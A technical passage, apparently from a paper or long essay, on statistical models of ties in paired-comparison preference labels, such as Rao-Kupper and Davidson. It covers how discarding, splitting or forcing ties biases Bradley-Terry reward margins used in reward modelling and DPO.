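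The experiment needs texts whose quality researchers can set in advance. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model write legal documents at three intended levels of quality, and lawyers' comparisons largely recovered the order, with an average rank correlation of 0.91. Three levels are too few to trace a threshold, and the distances between them are unknown. A checklist of 50 points would give a finer scale.

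Researchers could write responses that cover 10, 20, 30 or 40 points, and pair each with versions that cover a few more. They would replace each missing point with neutral text to keep the lengths equal. At each level, the threshold is the gap at which half the judgments are decisive. With k at 0.1, the predictions are far enough apart to test:

| Points covered by the weaker response | Threshold if merits count | Threshold if defects count |
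|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 4.0 | 0.9 |

If the threshold were constant, every row would show the same number. Testing six gaps at each of the four levels, with 200 judgments per gap, would take 4,800 judgments, about three times as many as Yang and colleagues collected from lawyers. The standard error of each share would be at most 3.5 percentage points. Researchers should mix the levels in random order, because Jastrow's confidence fell sharply when a series contained only small differences.

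They should also ask whether annotators notice a difference, separately from which response they prefer. *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* (2026) did this with audio. Listeners expressed a preference in 68% of trials, slightly less often than they could tell the recordings apart. Without the extra question, the data would not show whether a threshold grows because annotators stop noticing differences or because they stop caring about them.

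To find out whether annotators value every JND equally, the researchers would then need to collect prices, or choices between gambles, for the same texts. Suppose the thresholds grow with the texts' merits. If annotators would pay as much to go from 10 points to 11 as from 40 to 44, the compressed reward measures what they value, and developers can average it directly. If they would pay four times as much for the step from 40 to 44, developers should undo the logarithm before averaging.

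## The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models

A semiorder fixes the result of every comparison, so modeling inconsistent labels requires giving each outcome a probability. There are two standard ways to add ties to the Bradley-Terry model. Rao and Kupper (1967) assumed that people declare a tie when the difference they perceive between two items, which is noisy, falls below a threshold. Davidson (1970) chose a tie probability that leaves the odds between the two possible winners unchanged. Each model adds one parameter, which controls how readily people declare a tie.

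### A threshold on a noisy impression

The first threshold model assumed normally distributed noise. *Some aspects of paired-comparison experiments* (1959), a dissertation from Virginia Polytechnic Institute, proposes a model in which a judge declares a tie whenever the perceived difference lies between −t and t, as an alternative to forbidding, ignoring or splitting ties. Glenn and David published this model in 1960.

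Rao and Kupper used logistic noise, which gives the Bradley-Terry model when the threshold is zero. Suppose the reward margin between responses A and B is d, and the annotator perceives d + ε, where the noise ε is below any number x with probability σ(x). The annotator picks A if the perceived difference is above α, picks B if it is below −α, and otherwise records a tie. The probabilities follow directly:

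- A wins: P(ε > α − d) = σ(d − α)
- B wins: P(ε < −α − d) = σ(−d − α)
- Tie: 1 − σ(d − α) − σ(−d − α)

Many papers write θ for e^α, which turns the first line into

P(A wins) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + θ exp r(B))

The threshold therefore works like a handicap on both items. The model multiplies B's strength by θ when calculating the probability that A wins, and A's strength by θ when calculating the probability that B wins. Setting θ to 1 restores the Bradley-Terry model.

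Both d and α are measured relative to the noise, which has a standard deviation of about 1.8. Doubling an annotator's noise, the threshold and all the differences in quality would not change the probabilities of the labels.

### Keeping the odds of a win

Davidson started from an axiom that Luce proposed in 1959, three years after introducing semiorders. Applied to pairs, Luce's choice axiom requires the odds of A winning against B winning to equal the ratio of two fixed strengths. With rewards as the logarithms of the strengths, that means

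P(A wins) / P(B wins) = exp(d)

The Bradley-Terry model satisfies this axiom, but Chen and colleagues point out that the Rao-Kupper model does not. Suppose θ is 3, A is one unit of reward above B, and B is one unit above C. In the Rao-Kupper model, the odds of a win against a loss are 4.35 for A against B and for B against C. Under the axiom, the odds for A against C would be 4.35 × 4.35, or about 19, but the model gives 16.5.

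To keep the axiom, Davidson needed a second condition that determines the ties. He made the tie probability proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, which is the square root of their product. The rest is short:

1. By the axiom, the win probabilities are c·exp(d/2) for A and c·exp(−d/2) for B, for some number c.
2. Their geometric mean is c, so the tie probability is 2νc, where ν sets how common ties are.
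3. The three probabilities add up to one, so c = 1/(exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2) + 2ν).

A win, a tie and a loss for A therefore have probabilities in the ratio exp(d/2) : 2ν : exp(−d/2). Setting ν to 0 restores the Bradley-Terry model. (Some papers write ν where this formula has 2ν, so published values are not always comparable.)

Yan (2014), in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, notes that if every pair meets equally often, Davidson's model ranks competitors in the same order as the familiar tournament scoring of two points for a win, one for a tie and none for a loss. The rankings match because the best-fitting rewards make each competitor's expected points equal to its actual points. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, extend the model to choices among more than two items, which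 would suit a form that lets annotators name joint winners.

### How fast ties disappear

To compare the models, we can choose parameters that make equally good responses tie half the time. If such responses tie with probability f, then θ = (1 + f)/(1 − f) and ν = f/(1 − f). Setting f = 1/2 gives θ = 3 and ν = 1, the values Chen and colleagues used in their experiments. The threshold α is then log 3, or about 1.1.

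| Margin d | Rao-Kupper: win | Tie | Loss | Davidson: win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

As A's lead over B grows, the probability of a tie falls much more slowly in Davidson's model than in the Rao-Kupper model. When A is far ahead, each extra unit of margin divides the probability that B wins by about e, or 2.7, in both models. In the Rao-Kupper model, a tie requires the noise to cancel most of A's lead, and a loss requires it to cancel the lead and a little more. Both events lie in the same tail of the noise, so the tie probability falls by the same factor as the loss probability. In Davidson's model, when A is almost certain to win, the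 tie probability is roughly proportional to the square root of the loss probability, so each extra unit divides it by only √e, about 1.6.

We could tell the models apart by comparing how often ties and upsets occur, where an upset is a win for the worse response. With θ at 3, a tie is never more than eight times as likely as an upset in the Rao-Kupper model. In Davidson's model, this ratio grows without limit as the margin increases, reaching 24 at a margin of 5.

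Part of the contrast in the table, however, comes from a difference in units. For close pairs, a Davidson margin describes the same behaviour as a Rao-Kupper margin about two-thirds its size. At a margin of 1.5, Davidson's model gives probabilities of 0.46, 0.44 and 0.10, nearly the same as the Rao-Kupper probabilities at a margin of 1. The two models will therefore agree closely when fitted to the same labels, except on lopsided pairs. But their rewards will have different scales, so a developer who switches from one to the other should also adjust the penalty strength β.

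### When the models become semiorders

To see how the models relate to a semiorder, we have to separate quality from noise. Let Δ be the difference in quality between A and B, δ the discrimination threshold, and s the size of the noise. The margin is then d = Δ/s, the Rao-Kupper threshold is α = δ/s, and

P(A wins) = σ((Δ − δ)/s)

As s shrinks to zero, this probability goes to 1 if Δ is above δ and to 0 if Δ is below it. By the same argument, B wins if Δ is below −δ, and any Δ in between gives a tie. These are the rules of a semiorder, except that a pair exactly on the threshold gives a win half the time and a tie half the time.

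In Davidson's model, the ratio of wins to ties is exp(Δ/2s)/(2ν). If ν stays fixed while the noise s shrinks, this ratio grows without bound for any positive Δ, so in the limit the better item always wins, however small the difference. The limit is a weak order, in which only equal items can tie. With ν = 1, even equal items tie only half the time, and otherwise the winner is random. To reach a semiorder with threshold δ, ν has to grow as the noise shrinks, so that 2ν = exp(δ/2s).

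The Rao-Kupper model would also reduce to a weak order if we held θ fixed. The two models differ in what it makes sense to hold fixed. An annotator's threshold is a distance on the quality scale, and it can stay the same when the annotator becomes more careful. If it does, and θ starts at 3, halving the noise doubles α and raises θ to 9, so equally good responses tie 80% of the time instead of 50%. Davidson's ν has no interpretation as a distance, and the model does not specify how ν changes when annotators become more consistent.

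Even with noise, each model contains a semiorder. Say that A beats B when a win for A is the likeliest of the three outcomes. Comparing the formulas for a win and a tie shows that this happens when the margin is above

- log(θ − 2/θ) in the Rao-Kupper model, or 0.85 when θ is 3
- 2 log(2ν) in Davidson's model, or 1.39 when ν is 1

Suppose A is 0.6 above B and B is 0.6 above C. In the calibrated Rao-Kupper model, a tie is the most likely result for both pairs, with a probability of 0.47. For A against C, a win for A is most likely, at 0.53 against 0.38 for a tie. This matches the coffee drinker's pattern, but it appears only if ties are fairly common. If θ is 2 or less in the Rao-Kupper model, or ν is a half or less in the Davidson model, equally rated items tie no more than a third of the time, and a tie is never the most likely outcome at any margin.

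### Ordered categories or two stages

The Rao-Kupper model divides a line into three segments, for a loss, a tie and a win, with cutpoints at −α and α. The label depends on which segment the annotator's impression falls in. The cutpoints are symmetric because the model assumes that swapping the responses on the screen has no effect. The model is an ordered logit, also called a cumulative logit. Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, shows that adding cutpoints extends it to graded labels such as "slightly better" and "much better", and that using normal noise with two cutpoints gives Glenn and David's model.

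Davidson's model compares neighbouring categories instead. The log-odds of a win against a tie are d/2 − log(2ν), and those of a tie against a loss are d/2 + log(2ν), so the log-odds for each step up the scale depend on half the margin. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review, identifies it as the three-category case of another of Agresti's models, the adjacent-categories logit. In the seven-category case, if the odds of a mild preference for A against a mild preference for B are 3, the odds are 3² = 9 for moderate preferences and 3³ = 27 for strong ones.

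We can also read Davidson's model as two decisions. First the annotator decides whether to name a winner at all, with odds of

cosh(d/2) / ν

where cosh(x) is the average of eˣ and e⁻ˣ, so the odds rise as the responses move apart in either direction. If there is a winner, the annotator picks it by the ordinary Bradley-Terry rule. At a margin of 3 with ν at 1, the chance of a decisive judgment is 70%, and A wins 95% of those judgments, which gives the 67% in the table.

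The two models make different predictions about what happens when people use the tie button more freely. In Davidson's model, a larger ν removes wins and losses in equal proportion, so at a margin of 1, A wins 73% of the decisive judgments whatever the value of ν. In the Rao-Kupper model, a larger threshold filters out the weakest impressions, which are the most likely to be wrong. A's share of the decisive judgments rises from 73% with no threshold to 81% when θ is 3, and approaches 88% as θ grows. A developer could test this by asking the same annotators to label comparable pairs under strict and lenient instructions about ties. Signal detection theory predicts the Rao-Kupper result, since a stricter criterion should leave more accurate decisions. If a developer discards the ties, the remaining labels still follow the Bradley-Terry model under Davidson's account, but not under Rao and Kupper's.

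One common source of ties fits Davidson's model exactly. Developers often show an AI judge each pair in both orders and record a tie if its verdict flips, as Brocai and Becker did. Suppose the judge picks A with probability σ(m + b) when A comes first and σ(m − b) when A comes second, where m is the judge's margin and b its bias towards the first position. If the two verdicts are independent, multiplying the probabilities gives

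P(A wins both) = exp(m) / (exp(m) + exp(−m) + 2 cosh(b))

This is Davidson's formula with d = 2m and ν = cosh(b). A judge with no position bias has ν = 1 and ties equal items half the time, from inconsistency alone. With b = 1, ν is 1.54 and the judge ties equal items 61% of the time. These ties cannot be used to infer a threshold, because the judge never had the option of a tie. Here, the probability of a tie falls slowly as the items grow further apart because a tie takes only one mistaken verdict out of two, while an upset takes two.

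Two-stage models can depart from Davidson's formula. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) asked a language model to describe how pairs of texts differ, without giving it a list of features. Their statistical model gives one probability that the judge mentions a feature, such as work experience in a cover letter, and another that it favours the first text on that feature. The odds of a mention are proportional to cosh(d), rather than cosh(d/2) as in Davidson's model. As the gap d widens, the probability that the judge does not mention the feature therefore falls as quickly as the probability of a Rao-Kupper tie, but the choice of winner still follows Bradley-Terry, apart from a position bias. The rate at which ties become less likely and the odds among decisive judgments are separate assumptions,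 so evidence for Davidson's version of one does not support his version of the other.

### How well the models fit

Both models are easy to fit when each competitor has its own score. *A General Pairwise Comparison Model for Extremely Sparse Networks* (2020) shows that they are strictly log-concave, which rules out misleading local optima for the scores. Estimating θ or ν requires at least one tie. If a form forces a choice, the best-fitting values are θ = 1 and ν = 0, whatever the annotators' real thresholds are.

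The classic test data come from an experiment in which 30 secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon. Glenn and David, Rao and Kupper, and Davidson all used it to illustrate their models. The secretaries chose from seven categories, ranging from strong preference for one ribbon to strong preference for the other, and expressed no preference in 43 of the 300 comparisons. Agresti fitted the seven-category versions of the models. Their misfit scores were 48.2 for the adjacent-categories model, 49.8 for the cumulative logit and 54.8 for the version with normal noise, compared with about 53 expected from chance alone. All three fit well, and 300 comparisons are too few to choose between them. Yan compared the three-category models on the 2008 season of American professional football and found almost identical team strengths, but that season had only one tie.

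Chatbot comparisons provide far more ties. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) fitted both models to 1.37 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 language models, and 20.4% of the votes were ties. The average loss per vote was 1.0095 for Rao-Kupper and 1.0100 for Davidson, a difference of roughly 700 in log-likelihood over the whole dataset. That difference is too large to be due to chance if the votes are independent, but it has little practical importance, since both models give the outcome that occurred a typical probability of 36.4%.

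Ameli and colleagues found much larger errors when they used one tie parameter for every pair of models than when they gave each pair its own parameter, built by adding contributions from the two models. The table shows the typical error in the predicted number of ties for a pair of models, with more weight on pairs that had many votes. Held-out errors come from a random tenth of the data that they did not use for fitting. The columns use different amounts of data, so errors are best compared within each column.

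| Tie parameters | Rao-Kupper: fitted data | Held-out data | Davidson: fitted data | Held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for all pairs | 103.5 | 67.4 | 109.8 | 70.0 |
| One per model | 99.2 | 74.3 | 90.1 | 42.7 |
| Ten per model | 23.1 | 32.1 | 25.7 | 31.4 |
| Twenty per model | 16.8 | 66.4 | 17.2 | 73.4 |

With ten parameters per model, the held-out error falls by more than half under both formulas. With twenty, the fit to the original data keeps improving but nearly all of the held-out gain disappears, a clear sign of overfitting. Ameli and colleagues describe the overall improvement as two orders of magnitude, but for individual pairs of models the improvement is about sixfold on the fitted data and about twofold on new data.

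Like the earlier results on Arena draws, these fits are about whole language models rather than individual responses, so they do not show that the two formulas are equally good at describing an annotator's judgment of a single pair.

Wainer (2022), in *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms*, found that Davidson's model did much worse than cruder methods. Wainer treated machine-learning algorithms as competitors and datasets as matches. The more accurate algorithm on a dataset won, unless its lead was small compared with the variation between repeated tests, in which case the two tied. Wainer compared Davidson's model with three rules for handling ties in an ordinary Bradley-Terry model: counting a tie as a win for both sides, counting it as half a win for each, and ignoring it.

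With 16 algorithms and 132 datasets, Davidson's model scored 4,730 on a measure of predictive fit where lower is better, while the three rules scored between 760 and 824. Wainer also checked how often the observed counts fell inside ranges that should contain 90% of them. The ranges contained 85% to 95% of the win counts under the three rules, but only 47% of the win counts and 43% of the tie counts under Davidson's model. Wainer calls the model's poor result unexpected and doesn't explain it, but there are several possible reasons.

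The fit scores are not comparable because the three rules remove ties from the data before fitting, so their models predict only wins, while Davidson's predicts both wins and ties. But this difference cannot explain why the 90% ranges failed.

A single tie parameter may also fit these data badly. The 16 algorithms included three versions of gradient boosting, which probably tie with each other far more often than equally accurate but unrelated methods do. Some datasets were so easy that several algorithms had perfect scores, much as two chatbots can both answer an easy prompt correctly. If the single parameter is the problem, the cause is the same as in the chatbot data, and a Rao-Kupper model with one threshold would have fit poorly too.

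The last possibility is a mistake in the formula. Wainer's paper labels the win probability as conditional on there being no tie, yet keeps the term for ties in the denominator. Suppose two algorithms are equal and the parameter is set so that wins, ties and losses are equally likely. If the program also applied the formula to decisive results only, it would give each algorithm a one-third chance of winning a decisive result, instead of a half. Such an error would make both the win counts and the tie counts wrong, as they were in this study. Until somebody checks this, the study is weak evidence against Davidson's model.

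### Thresholds that vary

Giving each pair its own tie parameter improves the fit, but it can undo the semiorder. Suppose each response x contributes its own amount g(x) to the threshold. Without noise, A beats B when

u(A) − g(A) > u(B) + g(B)

This is an interval order, in which each response has an interval from u − g to u + g, so it can describe the long technical answer that ties with everything. If every pair has its own unrestricted threshold, strict preference need not be transitive. A could beat B and B could beat C while the threshold for A and C is large enough to make them tie. Strict preferences would still never form a cycle, since a response could only beat another with a lower score.

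Thresholds may also rise with quality. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, examined 19,453 games between chess masters whose ratings differed by at most 200 points. For a given difference in rating, draws were more common when the two players' average rating was higher, particularly near the top. Glickman suggests that strong players make fewer mistakes and are better at neutralizing each other's plans. He extends Davidson's model by replacing the constant 2ν with

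exp(β₀ + β₁ × average strength)

If β₀ is log 2 and β₁ is 0.5, two equal players of strength 0 draw half their games, while two at strength 2 draw 73% and two at −2 draw 27%. β₁ has to stay below 1, because otherwise the probability of a draw doesn't fall to zero as the stronger player improves. With the same β₀, a β₁ of 1 and an opponent at strength 0, a player is twice as likely to draw as to win, however strong that player becomes.

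This model could help show whether the best responses tie more often than mediocre ones separated by the same margin. In the ordinary models, adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt doesn't change the predictions. In this one, if β₀ and β₁ are the same for every prompt, the constant changes the predicted share of ties, so the tie rate helps determine the level of the rewards. When β₁ is positive, a prompt with many ties will appear to have excellent responses. That might be right for an easy question that every model answers correctly, but it would be badly wrong for a hard one where all the responses fail and annotators call the result a tie.

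Annotators differ as well. The review *Models for Paired Comparison Data* mentions a warning from Böckenholt and Dillon that people may use only some of the categories on a scale, which can bias the results. The simplest remedy is to give annotator k a separate threshold αₖ, so that A wins with probability σ(d − αₖ). Suppose one annotator has a threshold of 0.5 and another has a threshold of 2:

| Margin d | Ties, threshold 0.5 | Ties, threshold 2 | Average | Ties with one threshold (θ = 3) |
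|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 76% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 5% | 26% | 15% | 11% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 4.7% | 2.7% | 1.8% |

Together they call equally good items a tie half the time, as a single annotator with θ = 3 would, but their combined tie rate falls more slowly as the gap in quality grows. Pooled labels from annotators who each follow the Rao-Kupper model can therefore look a little like labels from Davidson's model. A developer who finds that Davidson's model fits a mixed dataset better should check whether pooling explains the fit before drawing conclusions about how individuals judge.

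Separate thresholds also make the meaning of a label depend on who gave it. A tie from the first annotator is good evidence of a small margin, much better than a tie from the second. The second's decisive judgments are more reliable, however: at a margin of 1, they favor the better response 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the first's. This information is lost if the dataset doesn't record who gave each label.

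Thresholds for individual prompts are harder to estimate. Tang and colleagues found more draws on easy and objective prompts, which might reflect smaller margins, larger thresholds or both. When a prompt has only one pair of responses and one label, we cannot tell which. A flexible model could fit every tie by raising the prompt's threshold, without bringing the two rewards closer together. At a threshold of 3, for instance, even a margin of 2 produces a tie 72% of the time. A developer could limit this by making the threshold depend on a few measured features of the prompt, such as its difficulty, or by collecting several responses and several labels for each prompt. Arnaudo and colleagues' model is constrained in a similar way. It has one tie parameter per feature, so the judge may be reluctant to mention a feature, but that reluctance is the same for every pair of texts.

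## What discarding, splitting or forcing ties does to the learned reward

If ties arise as Rao and Kupper or Davidson described, we can calculate what happens to a Bradley-Terry reward margin when developers discard ties, split each one into half a win for each side, or make annotators choose.

### What developers do with ties

Meta's comparison form had no tie option. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that annotators picked the response they preferred and rated it significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better than the other. Meta used only pairs with the top two grades for reward modelling and DPO, so every pair it discarded as too similar had a labelled winner. Chen and colleagues note that the developers of Qwen2 avoided close pairs differently, by sampling several responses to a prompt and using a reward model to pick the best and the worst.

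Discarding ties is still common. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compares answers to legal questions on a fixed series of criteria, such as faithfulness and correctness. Of its 3,600 comparisons, 1,220 produced a winner, and it left the rest out of training. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) trains reward models on scientists' ratings of AI-generated hypotheses and leaves out tied pairs because this raised accuracy. But the test pairs contained no ties either, so the accuracy figure doesn't show how leaving them out affected the reward margins between equally good hypotheses.

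*RENEW* (2026) compares discarding ties with giving them half labels, for models that predict how a simple environment will respond to actions. The differences were small and inconsistent. In the puzzle game Sokoban, including ties cut the baseline method's error from 0.115 to 0.086 but raised the new method's error from 0.078 to 0.085, and both changes were within the margin of error. These ties occurred only when two predictions had identical errors, so a half label was exactly right for them, which may not be true of ties reported by people.

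Splitting has also long been used in reward learning. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- or two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They gave each clip half a win if the person called the two equally good, and dropped the pair if the person could not compare them. Lee and colleagues follow the same convention in B-Pref. In a footnote about simulated judges, Christiano and colleagues remark that ties still give the reward model a lot of information "as long as they are not too common".

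Tang and colleagues describe how Chatbot Arena's rating system treated a draw as both a win and a loss, which amounts to half a win for each side. LMArena has since released Arena-Rank, the code behind its leaderboards, which fits a Bradley-Terry model and can optionally include features such as style. The same votes can produce different scores in other ranking software, because Evalica's *Bradley-Terry* function counts a tie as half a win by default, while Scorio's ignores ties.

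"Both are bad" votes need separate treatment. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a processed set of Arena votes, records a win as 1, a tie as 0.5, and a loss or a "both are bad" vote as 0. Reading every 0 as a win for the other model introduces a bias. At the rates of ties and "both are bad" votes that Chen, Zheng and Zhu found on Arena, this would make two equally good models appear 0.34 apart.

A few projects do keep ties. *Reward Lightning* (2026), on video generation, uses a tie model because the Bradley-Terry model often puts a sizeable margin between the scores of tied videos. *SoliReward* (2025) adds ties between good videos to its decisive judgments.

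### Three margins from the same labels

Edwards (2025), in *Drawn Games and Tied Pools*, gives an example from chess that works just as well for two responses. In 72 comparisons, A wins 32, B wins 8, and 32 are ties. There are at least three ways to turn these labels into a margin:

- Discarding the ties leaves 32 wins to 8, so the margin is log 4, or 1.39.
- Splitting them gives a score of 48 to 24, so the margin is log 2, or 0.69.
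- Fitting the Rao-Kupper model gives a margin of 0.93 and a threshold of 1.15.

Davidson's model gives a margin of 1.39, the same as discarding the ties. Both tie models reproduce the three counts exactly, so we cannot tell from these labels which margin is right.

In Davidson's model, the margin for a single pair depends only on the wins and losses, so in this example it would still be 1.39 with no ties or with three thousand. The statistician David questioned this feature, and Edwards shares the doubt because a long run of draws between two players naturally suggests that they are close. Edwards would first estimate the players' strengths, in a way consistent with counting a draw as half a win, and then estimate how readily they draw.

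Davidson's model is easier to defend if ties have little to do with the margin. An annotator who is tired of explaining choices might mark half of all pairs as ties, regardless of the quality of the responses. Those ties would carry no information about the margin, so splitting them would wrongly pull the estimated margin towards zero.

### The bias in each margin

With plenty of labels for each pair, a Bradley-Terry fit sets the margin to the log-odds of the labels that it receives. After discarding, these are the log-odds of a win for A against a win for B. Davidson's model makes them equal to d, so discarding causes no bias. In the Rao-Kupper model they are

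d + log[(1 + θeᵈ) / (θ + eᵈ)]

The extra term has the same sign as d, so discarding ties exaggerates every margin. We would expect this if the threshold filters out the least reliable impressions.

After splitting, each response's share is its probability of winning plus half the probability of a tie. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out the result for the Rao-Kupper model. They considered annotators who have to choose and flip a coin whenever they would have recorded a tie, which gives each side the same average share as splitting. Their theorem gives the learned margin as

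d + log[(2θ + (1 + θ²)e⁻ᵈ) / (1 + θ² + 2θe⁻ᵈ)]

The proof starts from A's share minus B's. The half-ties cancel, which leaves P(A wins) − P(B wins) under the Rao-Kupper model. Setting this equal to the corresponding difference under the Bradley-Terry model and solving for the learned margin gives the formula. The extra term now has the opposite sign to d, so the margin shrinks, but never by more than log[(1 + θ²)/2θ], which is about 0.51 when θ = 3.

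The table compares these results when equally good responses tie half the time (θ = 3 or ν = 1). The true margins are in each model's own units.

| True margin | Rao-Kupper, ties discarded | Rao-Kupper, ties split | Davidson, ties discarded | Davidson, ties split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.47 | 0.77 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.80 | 1.61 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3.98 | 2.54 | 3 | 1.5 |
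| 5 | 6.08 | 4.50 | 5 | 2.5 |

The last column is exactly half of the true margin in every row. *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019) explains why. Start from the fact that σ(d/2) and σ(−d/2) add up to one, and square the sum:

σ(d/2)² + 2σ(d/2)σ(−d/2) + σ(−d/2)² = 1

The three terms are Davidson's probabilities of a win, a tie and a loss when ν is 1. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to half labels is therefore the same as fitting this version of Davidson's model, except that the margins are half as large.

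Elo ratings, which count a draw as half a win, thus assume that equal players draw half their games. According to the paper, draws are less common than that in the competitions that use such ratings. About a quarter of the games in ten seasons of English Premier League football were draws. With half labels, the paper adds, σ of the fitted margin is the expected score rather than the probability of winning, because it includes half the probability of a tie.

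For close pairs, the bias has a simple form in both models. Let f be the share of equally good pairs that tie. Each small margin is then multiplied by the following factor:

| Share of equal pairs that tie (f) | Rao-Kupper, discarded (1 + f) | Rao-Kupper, split (1 − f²) | Davidson, split (1 − f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.20 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 1.80 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

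When ties are rare, splitting does little harm under the Rao-Kupper model. When they are common, it nearly erases the difference between close responses.

Meta's practice of dropping the two weakest grades also belongs in this table. If a grade depends on the size of the perceived difference, keeping only "better" and "significantly better" is equivalent to raising the threshold and then discarding the ties. Here f is the share of equally good pairs that would land in the discarded grades, and that share could easily be more than half.

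### What a change of β can repair

Halving every reward margin does not necessarily make the reward worse. The best policy multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(d/β), so halving the penalty strength β as well leaves the policy unchanged. This may be why half-wins have a better reputation in statistics than you would expect from the table. *Bradley-Terry Models in R*, the manual for the statistics package BradleyTerry2, calls them a "crude but simple device" and reports that in several classic datasets they gave results very similar to those of proper tie models after rescaling.

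If a developer keeps β fixed, the bias matters a great deal. At β = 0.1, a true margin of 1 should multiply the odds of the better response by about 22,000. Under the Rao-Kupper model with θ = 3, the factor becomes 2.4 million if the developer discards ties and 2,200 if they split them. DPO has the same problem because its ideal margin is also the log-odds of the preferences in the data, as Chen and colleagues show.

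Retuning β cannot remove the bias entirely under the Rao-Kupper model, because the factor depends on the margin. If a developer who discards ties adjusts β so that a true margin of 5 has the right effect on the policy, a true margin of 0.5 will act like 0.61. Discarding therefore exaggerates small margins relative to large ones. Splitting understates them, and the same adjustment makes a true margin of 0.5 act like 0.42.

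Tie rates also differ between prompts. Suppose annotators tie equally good responses 20% of the time on one prompt and 80% of the time on another. Discarding multiplies small margins by 1.2 on the first prompt and 1.8 on the second, while splitting multiplies them by 0.96 and 0.36. No single β can correct the margins on both prompts, so the policy will stay too close to the reference policy on one of them or move too far from it on the other.

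### Half labels, coin flips and wasted information

A half label and a coin flip have the same average effect, so with many labels they lead to the same margin. But a half label always moves the two rewards closer together, while a coin flip raises one of them at random, and these random changes take many flips to cancel.

We can measure how much information is lost with Fisher information, which describes how precisely a label determines the margin d. If each collected pair carries information I, n pairs give an estimate of d with a standard error of about 1/√(nI). Each possible label contributes the squared rate at which its probability changes with d, divided by that probability, and I is the sum of these contributions.

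The next table does this for the Rao-Kupper model with θ = 3. It assumes that the developer knows θ and corrects the bias by inverting the formulas above. The last column shows how many pairs the developer would need for a standard error of 0.2 when the margin is 1.

| Treatment of ties | d = 0 | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 | Pairs needed at d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modelled | 0.281 | 0.273 | 0.208 | 0.113 | 92 |
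| Half labels | 0.281 | 0.267 | 0.198 | 0.106 | 94 |
| Discarded | 0.281 | 0.178 | 0.063 | 0.020 | 141 |
| Coin flips | 0.141 | 0.139 | 0.110 | 0.061 | 180 |

Discarding ties loses no information about the margin when the responses are equally good. The probability of a tie peaks there, so a slight change in the margin hardly affects it, and a tie doesn't indicate which response is better. The loss grows with the margin, reaching 35% at a margin of 1 and 82% at a margin of 3. Although ties are most common between close responses, they still make up 11% of judgments at a margin of 3, where the worse response wins less than 2% of the time. Most of the evidence there about how far ahead the better response is comes from ties.

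Half labels preserve nearly all of the information about the margin. Under Davidson's model with a known ν they preserve all of it, because the total points, counting each tie as half a point, are a sufficient statistic for the margin. The main drawback of half labels is therefore bias, which doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. At a margin of 1, the uncorrected bias exceeds the standard error after about 45 comparisons with half labels and about 50 with discarding.

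*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* defends discarding ties on the grounds that modelling them "can only reduce the effective information per judgment". This is true of the judgments that remain: at a margin of 1, the average information is 0.304 per decisive judgment and 0.273 per label when ties are included. But 42% of the labels at that margin are ties, which the developer has already paid for, and discarding them leaves 0.178 per collected pair. Throwing away data can never increase the total information. The paper aims to detect whether one model is better than another, and the loss is small when the models are nearly equal, but a reward model also has to learn how large the margins are.

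### A chain of three responses

The treatments differ most visibly when an annotator ties x with y and y with z but prefers x to z, which is the pattern semiorders were invented to describe. Suppose the annotator judges each pair once.

With half labels, x has 1.5 points, y has 1 and z has 0.5. A Bradley-Terry fit chooses rewards that make each response's expected points equal to its actual points. By symmetry, the margin between x and y equals the margin between y and z. If we call it a, the equation for x is

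σ(a) + σ(2a) = 1.5

which gives a ≈ 0.76. The fit puts y halfway between the other two, as it should, and puts x about 1.51 above z.

If the developer discards the ties, x beats z in the only remaining row. Response y no longer appears in the data, so its reward could be anything. The margin of x over z has no upper limit either.

Ford described the general condition in 1957, and *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) states it in terms of a graph with an arrow from the winner of each comparison to the loser. A unique, finite Bradley-Terry fit exists only if we can get from any item to any other by following the arrows. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) stresses that comparisons can link all the items without meeting this condition. Here there is an arrow from x to z but no path back.

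Most preference datasets fail this test on nearly every prompt because they contain only one pair and one label per prompt. Reward models trained on them still produce finite rewards because training stops early and a single network scores every response. But the reward for y then depends entirely on data from other prompts, and could place y above x or below z.

Coin flips are more erratic. There are four equally likely ways for the two flips to fall:

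| Flip for x and y | Flip for y and z | Result of a Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| x wins | y wins | x above y above z, with unlimited margins |
| x wins | z wins | x above z above y, with unlimited margins |
| y wins | y wins | y above x above z, with unlimited margins |
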